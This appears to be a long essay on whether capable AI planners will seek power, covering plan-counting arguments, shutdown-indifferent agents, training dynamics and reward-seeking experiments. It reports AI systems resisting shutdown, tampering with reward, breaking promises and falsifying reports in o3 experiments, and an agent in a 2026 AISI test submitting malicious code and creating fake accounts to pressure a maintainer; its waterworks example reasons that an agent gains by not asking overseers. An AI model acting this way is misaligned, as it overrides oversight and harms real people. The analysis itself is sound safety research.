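He also argues that both claims depend on psychology. Suppose you have a few minutes in a hallway. A one-way door at one end leads to a room of apples, and one at the other end leads to a room of bananas. You can't eat both an apple and a banana, whatever you want and however you think. But the layout of the building doesn't determine which door you choose. Similarly, the world determines which plans would work and how well, but something still has to select one of them.

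Turner represents this selection by a function that takes the set of possible plans and returns one. He thinks people who say that the danger is in the task are assuming a function that returns the plan most likely to succeed. A different function could return the safe plan most likely to succeed. The alignment tax is how much the chance of success falls when the plan must be safe.

The time machine illustrates this. It has no mind, but it has a selection rule, which is to give whichever output leads to the most paperclips. Another machine could search the same futures, exclude every output that leads to somebody's death, and then give whichever remaining output leads to the most paperclips. The programmers would survive, even though this machine would be equally mindless and the facts about nanomachines would be the same.

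Bensinger partly accepts this. He says that a safe system would need internal machinery that draws from a much narrower set of plans, which are far less dangerous but still powerful enough to be useful. He thinks nobody knows how to build such machinery. He may be right, but his claim is about AI systems and how people make them, not about brain emulation.

### A hundred plans

An invented example shows how much the selection rule matters. Suppose exactly 100 plans could cure some disease and 95 of them are dangerous. The most promising dangerous plan has a 90% chance of success and the most promising safe plan has an 80% chance, so the alignment tax is 10 percentage points.

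The table shows what three planners would do at this tax and at three others. The first picks at random from the hundred plans. The second picks the plan most likely to succeed. The third screens out the dangerous plans without error, then picks the plan most likely to succeed from those left. In the last row, all hundred plans are dangerous.

| Best safe plan's chance of success | Alignment tax | Random picker | Success-maximiser | Planner that screens for safety |
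|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | None | Dangerous 95 times in 100 | Safe | Safe, succeeds 91% of the time |
| 80% | 10 points | Dangerous 95 times in 100 | Dangerous | Safe, succeeds 80% of the time |
| 30% | 60 points | Dangerous 95 times in 100 | Dangerous | Safe, succeeds 30% of the time |
| No safe plan | 90 points | Always dangerous | Dangerous | Does nothing |

The last row is what Turner calls the maximum tax. His example is torturing everyone forever, which nobody can do harmlessly. Here the danger is in the task itself, because any planner that attempts it is dangerous. In backward planning, such a danger is called a landmark, something that happens in every plan that reaches the goal. We don't need to count plans to show this. However, Turner notes that neither Bensinger nor Davis claims that tasks like brain emulation are of this kind.

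In the top row, choosing a safe plan doesn't lower the chance of success. Even the success-maximiser picks a safe plan, although 95% of the plans are dangerous. Turner says that if a system picks a dangerous plan when safe ones are this easy to find, the danger comes purely from the system's psychology.

Most interesting tasks are probably somewhere in the middle, where a planner has to trade safety against success. Suppose a planner values a cure at V and the harm done by a dangerous plan at D, and suffers that harm whether or not the plan succeeds. With a tax of 10 points, it picks the dangerous plan if

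0.9V − D > 0.8V

which means that D is less than a tenth of V. With a tax of 60 points, it picks the dangerous plan if D is less than six tenths of V. So a higher tax means that a planner has to care more about the harm in order to stay safe. The tax is a fact about the world, but D is a fact about the planner. Turner's own comparison is between Gemini Pro 3.0, one of Google's models, and "MechaHitler", a name that the chatbot Grok gave itself in 2025. Faced with the same plans and the same tax, he expects them to choose differently.

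Somebody could answer that companies will build success-maximisers anyway because these systems earn more. Turner regards this as an argument about economic competition. It might be a good one, but anyone making it has to explain why customers and developers would accept the danger, and the number of dangerous plans doesn't explain that.

The table also shows that the 95% directly affects only the random picker. The success-maximiser picks the plan with the best odds, regardless of how many others there are. If only five of the hundred plans were dangerous but one of those five had the best odds, it would pick that one. For a planner like this, the argument about plans is the single-goal argument applied to a goal that includes only success.

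The proportion of dangerous plans can still be evidence when we don't know which plan is best. If dangerous and safe plans had similar odds of success on the whole, the best of the hundred would have a 95% chance of being dangerous. Bensinger's point about resources and threats raises that chance, as long as the dangerous steps improve the odds of success. This is a reason to expect a positive tax, but we still need to know whether the planner would accept it.

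### Gas in two containers

The most interesting objection to Turner came from a commenter who agreed that the kind of AI matters in principle but thought this was a weak reply. If two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door, closing the door won't trap more than 55% of the particles on the left, because hardly any arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. With 100 particles, each equally likely to be on either side, the chance is about 14%. With 1,000 it is less than one in a thousand, and with 10,000, which is still vastly fewer than a real container holds, it is less than one in a billion billion.

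In principle, you could trap as many particles on the left as you liked by installing devices that track them and open the door only for those moving left. But nobody thinks this possibility undermines the explanation. In the same way, the commenter argued, "most programs that lead to brain emulation also kill everyone" could be the right first explanation of why a particular AI would kill everyone, even though somebody could in principle build an AI that picks from the exceptions.

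Turner disagreed somewhat, replying that it is still wrong to blame the space of programs rather than the way we pick from it, and that how much psychology matters depends on the task and its tax. The commenter answered that blaming the space could be fair as a first approximation, as it is with the gas, and that nobody in the discussion had shown whether AI resembles the gas.

This is a good objection to dismissing the count quickly. However, the count works so well for gas because the particles mix and the person closing the door doesn't know or care where any of them are. The moment of closing is therefore unrelated to the arrangement, so we should expect a common one.

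A planner is different because it chooses plans by their content. Almost every sequence of actions fails to cure cancer or emulate a brain, and a capable planner has to find one of the rare sequences that works. In that respect it resembles the devices that track the particles. The analogy holds only if the planner is extremely selective about success but danger has almost no effect on which successful plan it chooses.

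In the conversation about curing cancer, Wentworth argues that seeking resources is a simple strategy, whereas human values are complicated and take a lot of information to specify. A process that selected only for success might therefore find the simple strategy and miss most of the values. This assumes that information about human values doesn't enter the system some other way, but current AI systems learn from a huge amount of human writing.

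Quintin Pope made a similar point in the longer discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Any process that produces plans can be described as random sampling if we are free to choose the probabilities. This description is informative only if we say what the probabilities are and why training would produce them. Bensinger asserts that current methods will produce something closer to randomly sampled plans than to the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, but adds in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation.

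A commenter asked whether it isn't enough that an AI's probabilities differ from ours. Pope answered that people's probabilities differ too without giving them alien values, and that this holds even for split-brain patients, whose brains have a considerably different structure. Another commenter suggested restating the argument without random sampling. In this version, human plans have special features that come from our biology and culture, and artificial networks will lack them, so their plans will differ from ours much more than any two people's plans do. This is clearer, but it is openly a prediction about what networks learn.

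### What would show that AI resembles the gas

People who close a door at different times and for different reasons all get the same result. If AI planning were similar, systems trained differently by different companies would choose dangerous plans at about the same rate, and asking them to be careful would make little difference.

A more direct test would vary the share of successful plans that are dangerous. Researchers could build simulated tasks in which they know every plan that works, make the safe and dangerous plans equally long and equally likely to succeed, and change the dangerous share from 5% to 95%. If a system's rate of dangerous choices also rose from about 5% to about 95%, the count would explain its behaviour well. If the rate stayed close to zero, or close to 100%, something about the system would have to explain it.

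Such tests would only work for tasks simple enough for people to list the plans. Bensinger would probably say the tests miss the point, since he thinks plans seem safe today partly because they are weak. That worry is fair, but it leaves the claim about very hard tasks without direct evidence either way.

### From a count of goals to a count of plans

The plan-counting argument counts plans instead of goals, and the critics' question about training applies here too. The same formula, n/(n + k), applies if there are n dangerous plans for every safe one and training makes each safe plan k times as likely as each dangerous one. With n = 19, as in the example, the probability of a dangerous plan is 95% if k = 1 but only 5% if k = 361. For a very hard task, n might be far higher than 19, but k might be far higher too.

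Turner leaves open the weaker conjecture that training a system hard for success may tend, by default, to produce a psychology that selects dangerous plans, in large part because such plans are so common. This is a prediction about which psychology training will produce, so it is consistent with the view that a system's psychology determines which plans it selects.

The number of dangerous plans could matter even for a system that tries to be safe. Suppose that 40 dangerous plans are more likely to succeed than the best safe one, and that the system's safety screen misses each of them 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the system picks the most promising plan that passes the screen, the chance that it picks a dangerous one is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. With only two such plans, the chance would be 19%. With 40 plans and a screen that misses one in a thousand, it would be about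 4%. A more capable planner can find more such plans, so its screen has to improve as its search does, but training that rewards only success does not directly reward a better screen.

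## Capable planners that do not seek dangerous power

A safety screen rejects plans that a search has already found. Other limits act earlier, by changing the planner's goals or the steps it considers. Several of these limits are compatible with planning well, so an agent could be good at reaching distant goals and still never go from acquiring useful resources to seeking control over people.

### Caring about conduct as well as results

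In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares linked long tasks to persistence. Steven Byrnes's review of the post describes three ways to avoid dangerous power-seeking. First, an agent can want a distant result and also want to act with integrity, as people often do, and it can put integrity first when the two conflict. Second, developers could design the agent's desire for the result so that betraying people never looks attractive to it. Byrnes thinks this is sound in principle but doubts that it is practical. Third, people could stay involved in decisions instead of building systems that pursue long-term goals on their own.

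Byrnes develops the point about integrity in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. (A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off.) He distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action from preferences that also depend on what happens along the way. An agent that wants humans to end up in control could take control for fifty years and then hand it back, but one that wants humans to remain in control would reject that plan. Byrnes suggests giving an AI system both a distant goal, such as making paperclips, and a wish for humans to remain in control. He thinks such a system would be only modestly less powerful than a pure paperclip maximiser, since it could still invent new subgoals and pursue them.

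How well this works depends on how strong the preference about conduct is. Suppose a system that supplies medicines could deliver 4 extra units a year by deceiving a regulator once, and that it dislikes this deception as much as losing 10 units. It stays honest if it has two years left but lies if it has three. A longer horizon can therefore outweigh an aversion of fixed size, but not one that rules out deception however large the gain.

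The preference also has to be about the agent's own conduct, because an agent that wants to minimize deception in the world would tell one lie to prevent ten others.

One commenter on Byrnes's post points out that an agent that cares only about the future can still care about the past through records. For example, it can want a logbook of every event to show that humans stayed in control. Byrnes replies that the agent will falsify the logbook if it can. If nobody can falsify it, the agent in effect has a preference about conduct.

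The same commenter worries that the planner would look for ways to fool whatever part of it recognises human control. Byrnes answers with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. Sally would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had saved it, because she judges each plan by whether she expects it to save the forest. But Byrnes accepts that Sally and a colleague with the same aim might disagree about strange cases, and that an AI system's idea of human control could similarly differ from ours.

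Byrnes's later post *Foom & Doom 2* is more pessimistic. It predicts that, without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals ruthlessly. It discusses the argument that an agent with mixed preferences will, on reflection, keep only those about results. This could happen because an agent that wants more medicines in ten years has a reason to remove any future scruples that would get in the way, and wanting to be honest now gives it no reason to be honest next year. The argument is weaker if the agent also wants to stay honest, or thinks that removing its own scruples would violate its integrity.

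Tarsney considers agents that care about their own actions. Such an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, so we can't be certain that it will choose the stronger position, even one with room in every direction. Tarsney suggests that agents might still tend to seek power, because if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. This is a counting assumption, and a developer who trains a system to defer to people is trying to make the aversion more likely.

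### Searching only some of the possible actions

A chess program searches only legal moves, so it doesn't need values to keep it from blackmailing its opponent or renting more processors. Within the game, it shows something like instrumental convergence. It tries to win material and promote pawns, because an extra queen helps with almost any attack. Omohundro's chess robot has much the same goal, but it can also act outside the game.

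Other useful systems could work like the chess program. One commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes a system that takes the prices of components and returns a design, but has no concept of an outside world. Such a system cannot represent taking over a factory and has no reason to do it.

The commenter who raised the logbook argues to Byrnes that the rules of a board game are simple enough to write into a program's set of actions, but that the constraint of staying under human control is not. The constraint may also have to become more sophisticated as the agent's plans do. For example, a system that only picks trucks and routes for medicine deliveries has a fairly safe list of actions. If it can also email suppliers, its possible actions include sending any promise, threat or lie it can write.

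Byrnes thinks systems without goals in the outside world are too weak for the work he most wants AI to do, such as original safety research or inventing powerful technology. He expects that work to require a system that finds and pursues new subgoals. If he is right, restricting a system's actions is good protection for tasks that can be done within those restrictions, such as chess or route planning, but many of the most ambitious tasks can't be.

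### Goals that allow for stopping

An agent with a wide choice of actions may still have little use for power if its goal concerns only the near future. Byrnes expects an agent that cares how the world will be in ten years to seek power almost whatever it wants. He expects an agent that cares how the world will be in five seconds to do so much less, especially if its preferences change every five seconds. An agent that cares only about what it is doing now wouldn't seem to be pursuing a goal at all. A commenter doubts that such an agent has preferences, but Byrnes points out that someone can prefer to hold a fork in their left hand without wanting anything about the future.

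A deadline limits which resources are worth acquiring, but it doesn't limit what an agent will do to meet it. If the agent has to deliver medicine tonight, taking someone else's truck may be the fastest way.

A long-term goal can also allow for the agent being stopped. One approach is to give the agent the same goal as the people in charge, so that it treats their decision to stop it as evidence that something is wrong. However, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a rational person and an AI assistant who have exactly the same goal but may each see only part of the situation, and shows that the assistant can still have a reason to avoid shutdown.

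For example, suppose a waterworks is worth 10 if the water is clean and −100 if it isn't. A laboratory result makes the agent 99% sure the water is clean, but the agent can't pass the result on. The town council would catch any contamination, but it would also cancel half of all sound projects over unfounded rumours. Starting the pumps without asking is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 on average. Asking first is worth 0.99 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.95. The agent should therefore avoid asking, even by the council's own standards.

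According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, some obvious remedies can make the problem worse. It also notes that the shared payoffs may not capture everything the person wants. The council might want to make the final decision even if it sometimes decides badly. An agent that respects this must accept being stopped even when it is confident, perhaps correctly, that stopping is a mistake.

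### Having no preference about how long to run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that have no preference about when people switch them off. Such an agent can prefer one life to another of the same length, for instance because it makes more paperclips in the first. But it has no preference between lives of different lengths, so it would choose at random if given a direct choice between them.

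Thornley's agents have no preference between lives of different lengths, but they don't value all lengths equally. Thornley compares them to someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with chips to plain mint. We can't represent these preferences by giving each flavour a number, because pistachio would have to equal two different numbers. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. The agents' preferences have a much larger gap than the ice cream eater's, since no number of extra paperclips would make them prefer a longer life to a shorter one.

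Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will never give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Similarly, someone who has no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the shopkeeper to make one of them more likely. This is part of Thornley's reply to the objection that the agent would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world hardly ever chooses between definite lengths, because it could be switched off early or late whatever it does, and its choice affects only the probabilities.

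In one of his examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend resources on resisting it.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each time shutdown could happen. Allowing it gives the agent one more paperclip whether shutdown is early or late, so the agent allows it. This is a form of dominance, and it doesn't require knowing how common any goal is. It holds for almost any goal, provided that resisting uses up something the agent could have put toward that goal.

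The agent can still make long-term plans. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. Earning now is better if shutdown is early, and waiting is better if shutdown is late. For such cases, Thornley derives a rule that adds up an option's value for each length, ignoring how the agent's choice affects the probabilities. Earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. You might act similarly if you were certain that you couldn't change your chance of dying at any moment, still saving for old age but not paying to live longer.

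Thornley's agents might also be reckless. In another example, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. It earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards, and the chance of that is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing only $3, but for any given length of time the agent runs, stealing brings in $1 more, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then switch it off and retrain it to care about not stealing. This is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but it may not help if the theft has already done serious damage.

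Thornley discusses other gaps in the protection. An agent might happen to build its factory on top of the only off switch, so people should have several switches. It might also create other agents that do resist shutdown, although exact copies would share its lack of preference. And before important news arrives, it might build a robot that will prevent shutdown only if the news is good. Late shutdowns would then tend to go with good news, which improves the agent's prospects given a late shutdown, from $2.50 to about $3.33 in Thornley's example. He expects the cost of building such a robot to make this uncommon.

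Thorstad has a more basic objection. He compares these agents to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he would be better off not having paid. The tax dodger's mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one situation to the other. The tax dodger prefers freedom to jail, but Thornley's agent doesn't prefer a long life to a short one.

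That answers the objection that the agent is irrational, but its users may still want it to keep working. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins on a small grid and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. A conventional agent learns to press the button and collects both coins. An agent trained in Thornley's way presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins the longer game offers.

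Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (2026). They trained two small language models on 2,048 written choices, with a lower reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. They then gave the models 500 choices of a new kind, in which a model could pay to make a late shutdown more likely. The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B.

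This is encouraging, but both models still had a substantial probability of paying. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so was better for every length, so it may partly have learned not to interfere with shutdown rather than the preferences Thornley describes. Both models also made these choices in written scenarios, which are much simpler than real work.

### What the limits cost

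People who expect AI to seek power make the same objection to all of these proposals. Each limit rules out some plans, so a planner can do no better at its main goal with the limit than without it, and may do worse. As tasks get harder or competition increases, developers will be tempted to weaken the limit.

However, limiting the options a planner considers may not reduce its performance at all. A chess program that considers only legal moves can still beat any human. So the reply needs evidence that the performance loss, or "alignment tax", is large on tasks people care about. It also needs evidence that developers would weaken the limit rather than accept the loss, and that systems without the limit would use their freedom to gain dangerous power.

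A limit's effect on longer tasks is particularly important because small losses at every step add up, as the risk of interruption does. If a limit lowers the chance of getting through each step from 99.9% to 99%, the chance of finishing a hundred steps falls from 90% to 37%. A single approval with a 1% chance of refusal lowers the chance of finishing by at most one percentage point, however long the task is. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to compare the same system with and without the limit on tasks of increasing length.

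The existing evidence doesn't settle this. Byrnes judges that an agent with mixed preferences would be only modestly less powerful, but offers no measurement. Cullen and colleagues found that simple agents trained in Thornley's way scored 11% or 18% higher on new grids than conventional ones, depending on the learning algorithm. But their measure compares each agent with the best possible score for the length of game it chose, so it leaves out the loss that Thorstad describes.

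Competition also doesn't remove every limit that reduces performance. Thorstad points out that we may be willing to accept worse performance in return for privacy or less bias. He worries that an overly pessimistic view of why systems resist shutdown will lead developers to sacrifice performance for limits they don't need.

### How much power, and at what price

Even an agent with none of these limits might want only a little power. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

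- Goal Realization: some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money helps with many of Thorstad's goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but his other values keep him from robbing a bank, let alone seeking control over humanity. Showing that money or computing power is useful to an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, or that it will seek control over humanity. Each of those claims needs further premises about what else the agent values and how much.

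Slightly wrong goals are not enough to make an agent seek dangerous power. For example, nobody should expect an agent to take over the world because it cares a little too much about whether people drink green tea. Thorstad describes two more serious faults. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success at it would outweigh that harm.

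For example, suppose that people would want an agent to count the loss of human control as a harm of 1 million units. An agent that puts the harm at 10 units underweights it. Another agent might get the harm right but value each telescope it builds at 1 unit. If taking control lets it build 1,000 extra telescopes a year, the telescopes' total value exceeds the harm after a thousand years. A long horizon can therefore make seemingly reasonable values dangerous, provided that the agent always wants more telescopes and counts the harm only once, as with the one-off loss of the desert.

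Thorstad agrees that training can produce mistaken goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such examples, which mostly come from very simple systems, fall far short of showing that capable systems will have faults as large as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. The theorems about agents stripping a region of its resources don't show this either, because they assume the agent cares little about the region.

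### When one agent's power reduces another's

An agent could also want a lot of power without wanting anyone else to have less. The deferential friends in Tarsney's pizza example all have absolute power over the toppings at once, because each could get any topping just by asking.

This is possible because the definition takes the other people's dispositions as given. If we instead counted only what someone can bring about whatever the others do, one person's ability to get an outcome would limit everyone else's ability to prevent it. For example, if one friend can guarantee a 90% chance of mushrooms on the pizza, nobody else can guarantee more than a 10% chance of keeping them off.

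Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that wants power would also want to disempower others. Plausibly, it depends on how much opposition the agent expects. A system that supplies medicines gains nothing by taking over hospitals, because they want the medicines and will accept its deliveries. But if electricity ran short, the system's refrigerated warehouses might compete with people's homes for it, and then the system would have a reason to want some influence over who gets electricity.

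A plan that covers more years is more likely to run into a serious shortage, which makes such conflicts harder to ignore. A far-sighted system therefore has more reason to prepare, but it could do that by buying generators, without taking control of the grid.

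## Whether training on long tasks teaches AI systems to seek power

A system that supplies medicines might buy generators because it has worked out that a shortage is likely. It might also buy them out of habit, because stocking up earned reward in most of its training tasks. A system can learn this habit even if it plans poorly and no one draws its goal at random.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes this argument in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". Developers train AI systems on many kinds of tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and gaining power can help with many of them. Training may therefore teach systems a general tendency to gain power, which they then bring to their work in the real world, at people's expense. Amodei doesn't accept the argument as it stands, but it improves on an argument about possible goals because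 it is about what training does.

Whether training teaches a system to seek power still depends on a count, but of tasks that a developer actually gave the system. Suppose that getting extra access at the start, such as permission to use more computers, raises the reward by 0.1 in 700 of 1,000 tasks and lowers it by 0.1 in the other 300, where it wastes time. On average, extra access adds 0.04, so training strengthens the habit of getting it. If the developer penalises needless access, so that it lowers the reward by 0.3 in those 300 tasks, the average becomes −0.02 and training weakens the habit. The critics' point about random goals doesn't apply to this count, which the developer could in principle check by going through the tasks. A system that can tell the two kinds of task apart might also learn to get extra access only where it helps.

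### How a habit spreads

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. For a habit that each attempt at a task either shows or doesn't, a simple version is

change in p per step = η × p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

Here p is the share of attempts that show the habit, R₁ is the average reward of those attempts, R₀ is the average reward of the others, and η is the speed of learning.

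Training could make AI systems gain extra access more often even if the access doesn't raise the reward, just because the most careful attempts happen to include it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait became more common when it tended to go with quality and rarer when it tended to go with poor quality.

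The starting share also matters. Suppose the odds that an attempt shows the habit double every 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, a habit that began in 1% of attempts appears in 91% of them, but one that began in one attempt in a million appears in only about 0.1%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behaviour's starting share and its advantage under the reward function together gave better predictions of how it would change in training. A related equation, fitted to a single training run, predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

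If no attempt shows a habit, p is zero and the habit can't spread, however useful it would be. A system that practises coding on an isolated computer can't take over a company there, so training can't directly reward a takeover. But the system can practise getting permissions, keeping its programs running and finding ways round blocked routes. The argument about power therefore depends on these small habits generalising into attempts to control people, which the equation doesn't cover.

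### More variety with the same amount of training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such effects. It describes how often a model shows a trait and the separate training pressures that raise or lower that rate. Van der Weij and colleagues want to quantify these pressures because most arguments about them have so far been qualitative. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

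An example shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts, and a trick that works on only one task takes 100 attempts to learn. With ten tasks, the system gets 1,000 attempts at each, which is plenty to learn a trick for every task. With 1,000 tasks, it gets only ten attempts at each, which is too few. In both cases, the system gets 10,000 attempts to practice a strategy that carries over perfectly from task to task.

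An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, presents a fuller model. In each task, the system can either seek reward, by reasoning about what will earn it, or use a task-specific skill. Which approach wins depends on how well each works at first, how quickly it improves with practice, and how much of that improvement transfers to other tasks. In simulations, more varied tasks let reward-seeking win from a lower starting share, as long as it has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills. The post warns against taking the details too seriously, since some of the assumptions are unrealistic. One commenter points out that ordinary abilities like arithmetic also transfer well, so transfer doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from them.

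A footnote in *Physics of RL* extends the reasoning to power-seeking, provided that power helps in enough of the training. This condition is harder to meet for power than for reward, because attempts to earn reward help whenever they succeed. Power takes time to gain and may not be worth having in a short task, like the machine that needed more than ten steps to yield a net gain. So longer training tasks should give more reward to agents that gather resources first.

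However, keeping training tasks short might not keep a system's plans short. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn to reach nearby goals and are then tested on distant ones. Suppose an agent heads for a distant goal the same way it would head for a waypoint on the best route there. They prove that if such an agent acts optimally for every nearby goal, from every starting point, it also acts optimally for goals at any distance. Real agents become less reliable as the distance grows. If each doubling of the distance cuts the success rate by a tenth, an agent that always reaches nearby goals still reaches goals 32 times as far away 59% of the time. The result concerns an agent's ability to reach goals rather than a tendency to seek power, and the agents were not language models. But it is a reason not to assume that a system's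 plans will be as short as its training tasks.

### Amodei's doubts and the replies

Amodei thinks people who predict certain disaster have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. In his experience, it is very hard to work out from first principles how a system will generalise from millions of training environments. He particularly doubts the assumption that a model will pursue a single narrow goal. Models first learn a wide range of humanlike motivations from an enormous amount of human writing, and he believes later training mostly selects among these rather than creating a new goal. He still considers power-seeking a real risk, though not an inevitable one.

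This depends partly on how common power-seeking is before training on long tasks begins. Human writing presumably contains few examples of people who are asked for an app and respond by trying to seize a data centre, so training would have to strengthen that response a great deal before it became common.

One critic replied in an online discussion that a system with no tendency to gain power wouldn't be capable enough for what people want from it. The critic argued that even if somebody built a capable one, somebody else could build a stronger one by leaving out the restraint. The critic thinks we can already see how effective power-seeking is in markets, biology and computer security, especially where competition is fierce.

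Another reader answered with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly raise its chances of finishing a program. It could still simply write the program, because training has shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code gets written. Human experts also often see the right move without comparing the consequences of every option. But the same reader pointed out that some tasks, such as getting to the Moon, can't be done without working out consequences.

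The programming agent is a good answer to the claim that useful systems must seek power, and it is most convincing for work that resembles the training tasks. On a long project that nobody has attempted before, trained habits may not be enough, and the agent would have to plan. The critic mostly describes what would be effective, and we can't infer from that what training will produce. The prediction that somebody will remove the restraint is about developers' incentives.

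Good habits can also generalise. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) describe an OpenAI experiment in which rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved their behaviour on a broad range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, but found much weaker effects on other models. If training on varied tasks can spread a tendency to gain power, it can probably also spread a tendency to accept correction, so the outcome depends heavily on what developers reward.

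### Whether later training makes a model side with its grader

The best evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces a general strategy is about reward rather than power. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intend.

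In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or the developers' by giving it false beliefs about both. They train two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learns that the grader prefers A and the developers prefer B, and the other learns the reverse. The model is a reward-seeker to the extent that the copies then behave differently, each following what it thinks the grader prefers.

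They first tried this on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The disagreements were about trivial coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader, whether the conflicting preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the disagreement didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little, so the later stages hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear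 in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then choose between breaking the promise and failing at its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 trials per condition.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
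|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late stage already broke its promise at about the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Its behavior changed much more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

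These results support the idea that training can strengthen a strategy that works across tasks, at least in this run. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training and o3's differ in too many ways for this to refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

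### Why seeking reward is not yet seeking power

A reward-seeking model will accept shutdown if it believes that the grader rewards it for doing so. The o3 experiments worked because the researchers could redirect the model by changing its beliefs about the grader.

The horizon matters here too. Suppose someone grades the medicine system every Friday on that week's deliveries, and the system cares only about that grade. It has a reason to secure this week's electricity but not next year's. It would have more use for lasting power if it wanted high grades for decades, or if taking over the grading would let it choose its own grades. Højmark and colleagues mention that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process. They also note that a model might seek reward only to protect some other goal from retraining, and their method doesn't distinguish this from wanting reward for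 its own sake.

Seeking reward doesn't require much foresight either. A commenter on *Physics of RL* describes a system that tampers with its own reward a little by accident, gets a higher reward, and so tampers more, until it does so reliably. The system could end up preventing people from changing its reward, even though it never planned to. That outcome would be just as bad as a planned one, but it wouldn't support the claim that power-seeking follows from planning, because it would come from a long series of reinforced accidents.

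In the o3 experiments, the model broke a promise about an editing tool in order to finish a task. This was dishonest, but it gave the model no lasting control over anything.

### An attack on a real person during a test

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, more closely resembles the water project, where an agent had to choose between relying on people and controlling them. In July 2026, AISI was testing several models on a security challenge that required an agent to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

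The maintainer didn't accept it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs AISI reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately switched internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and it acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

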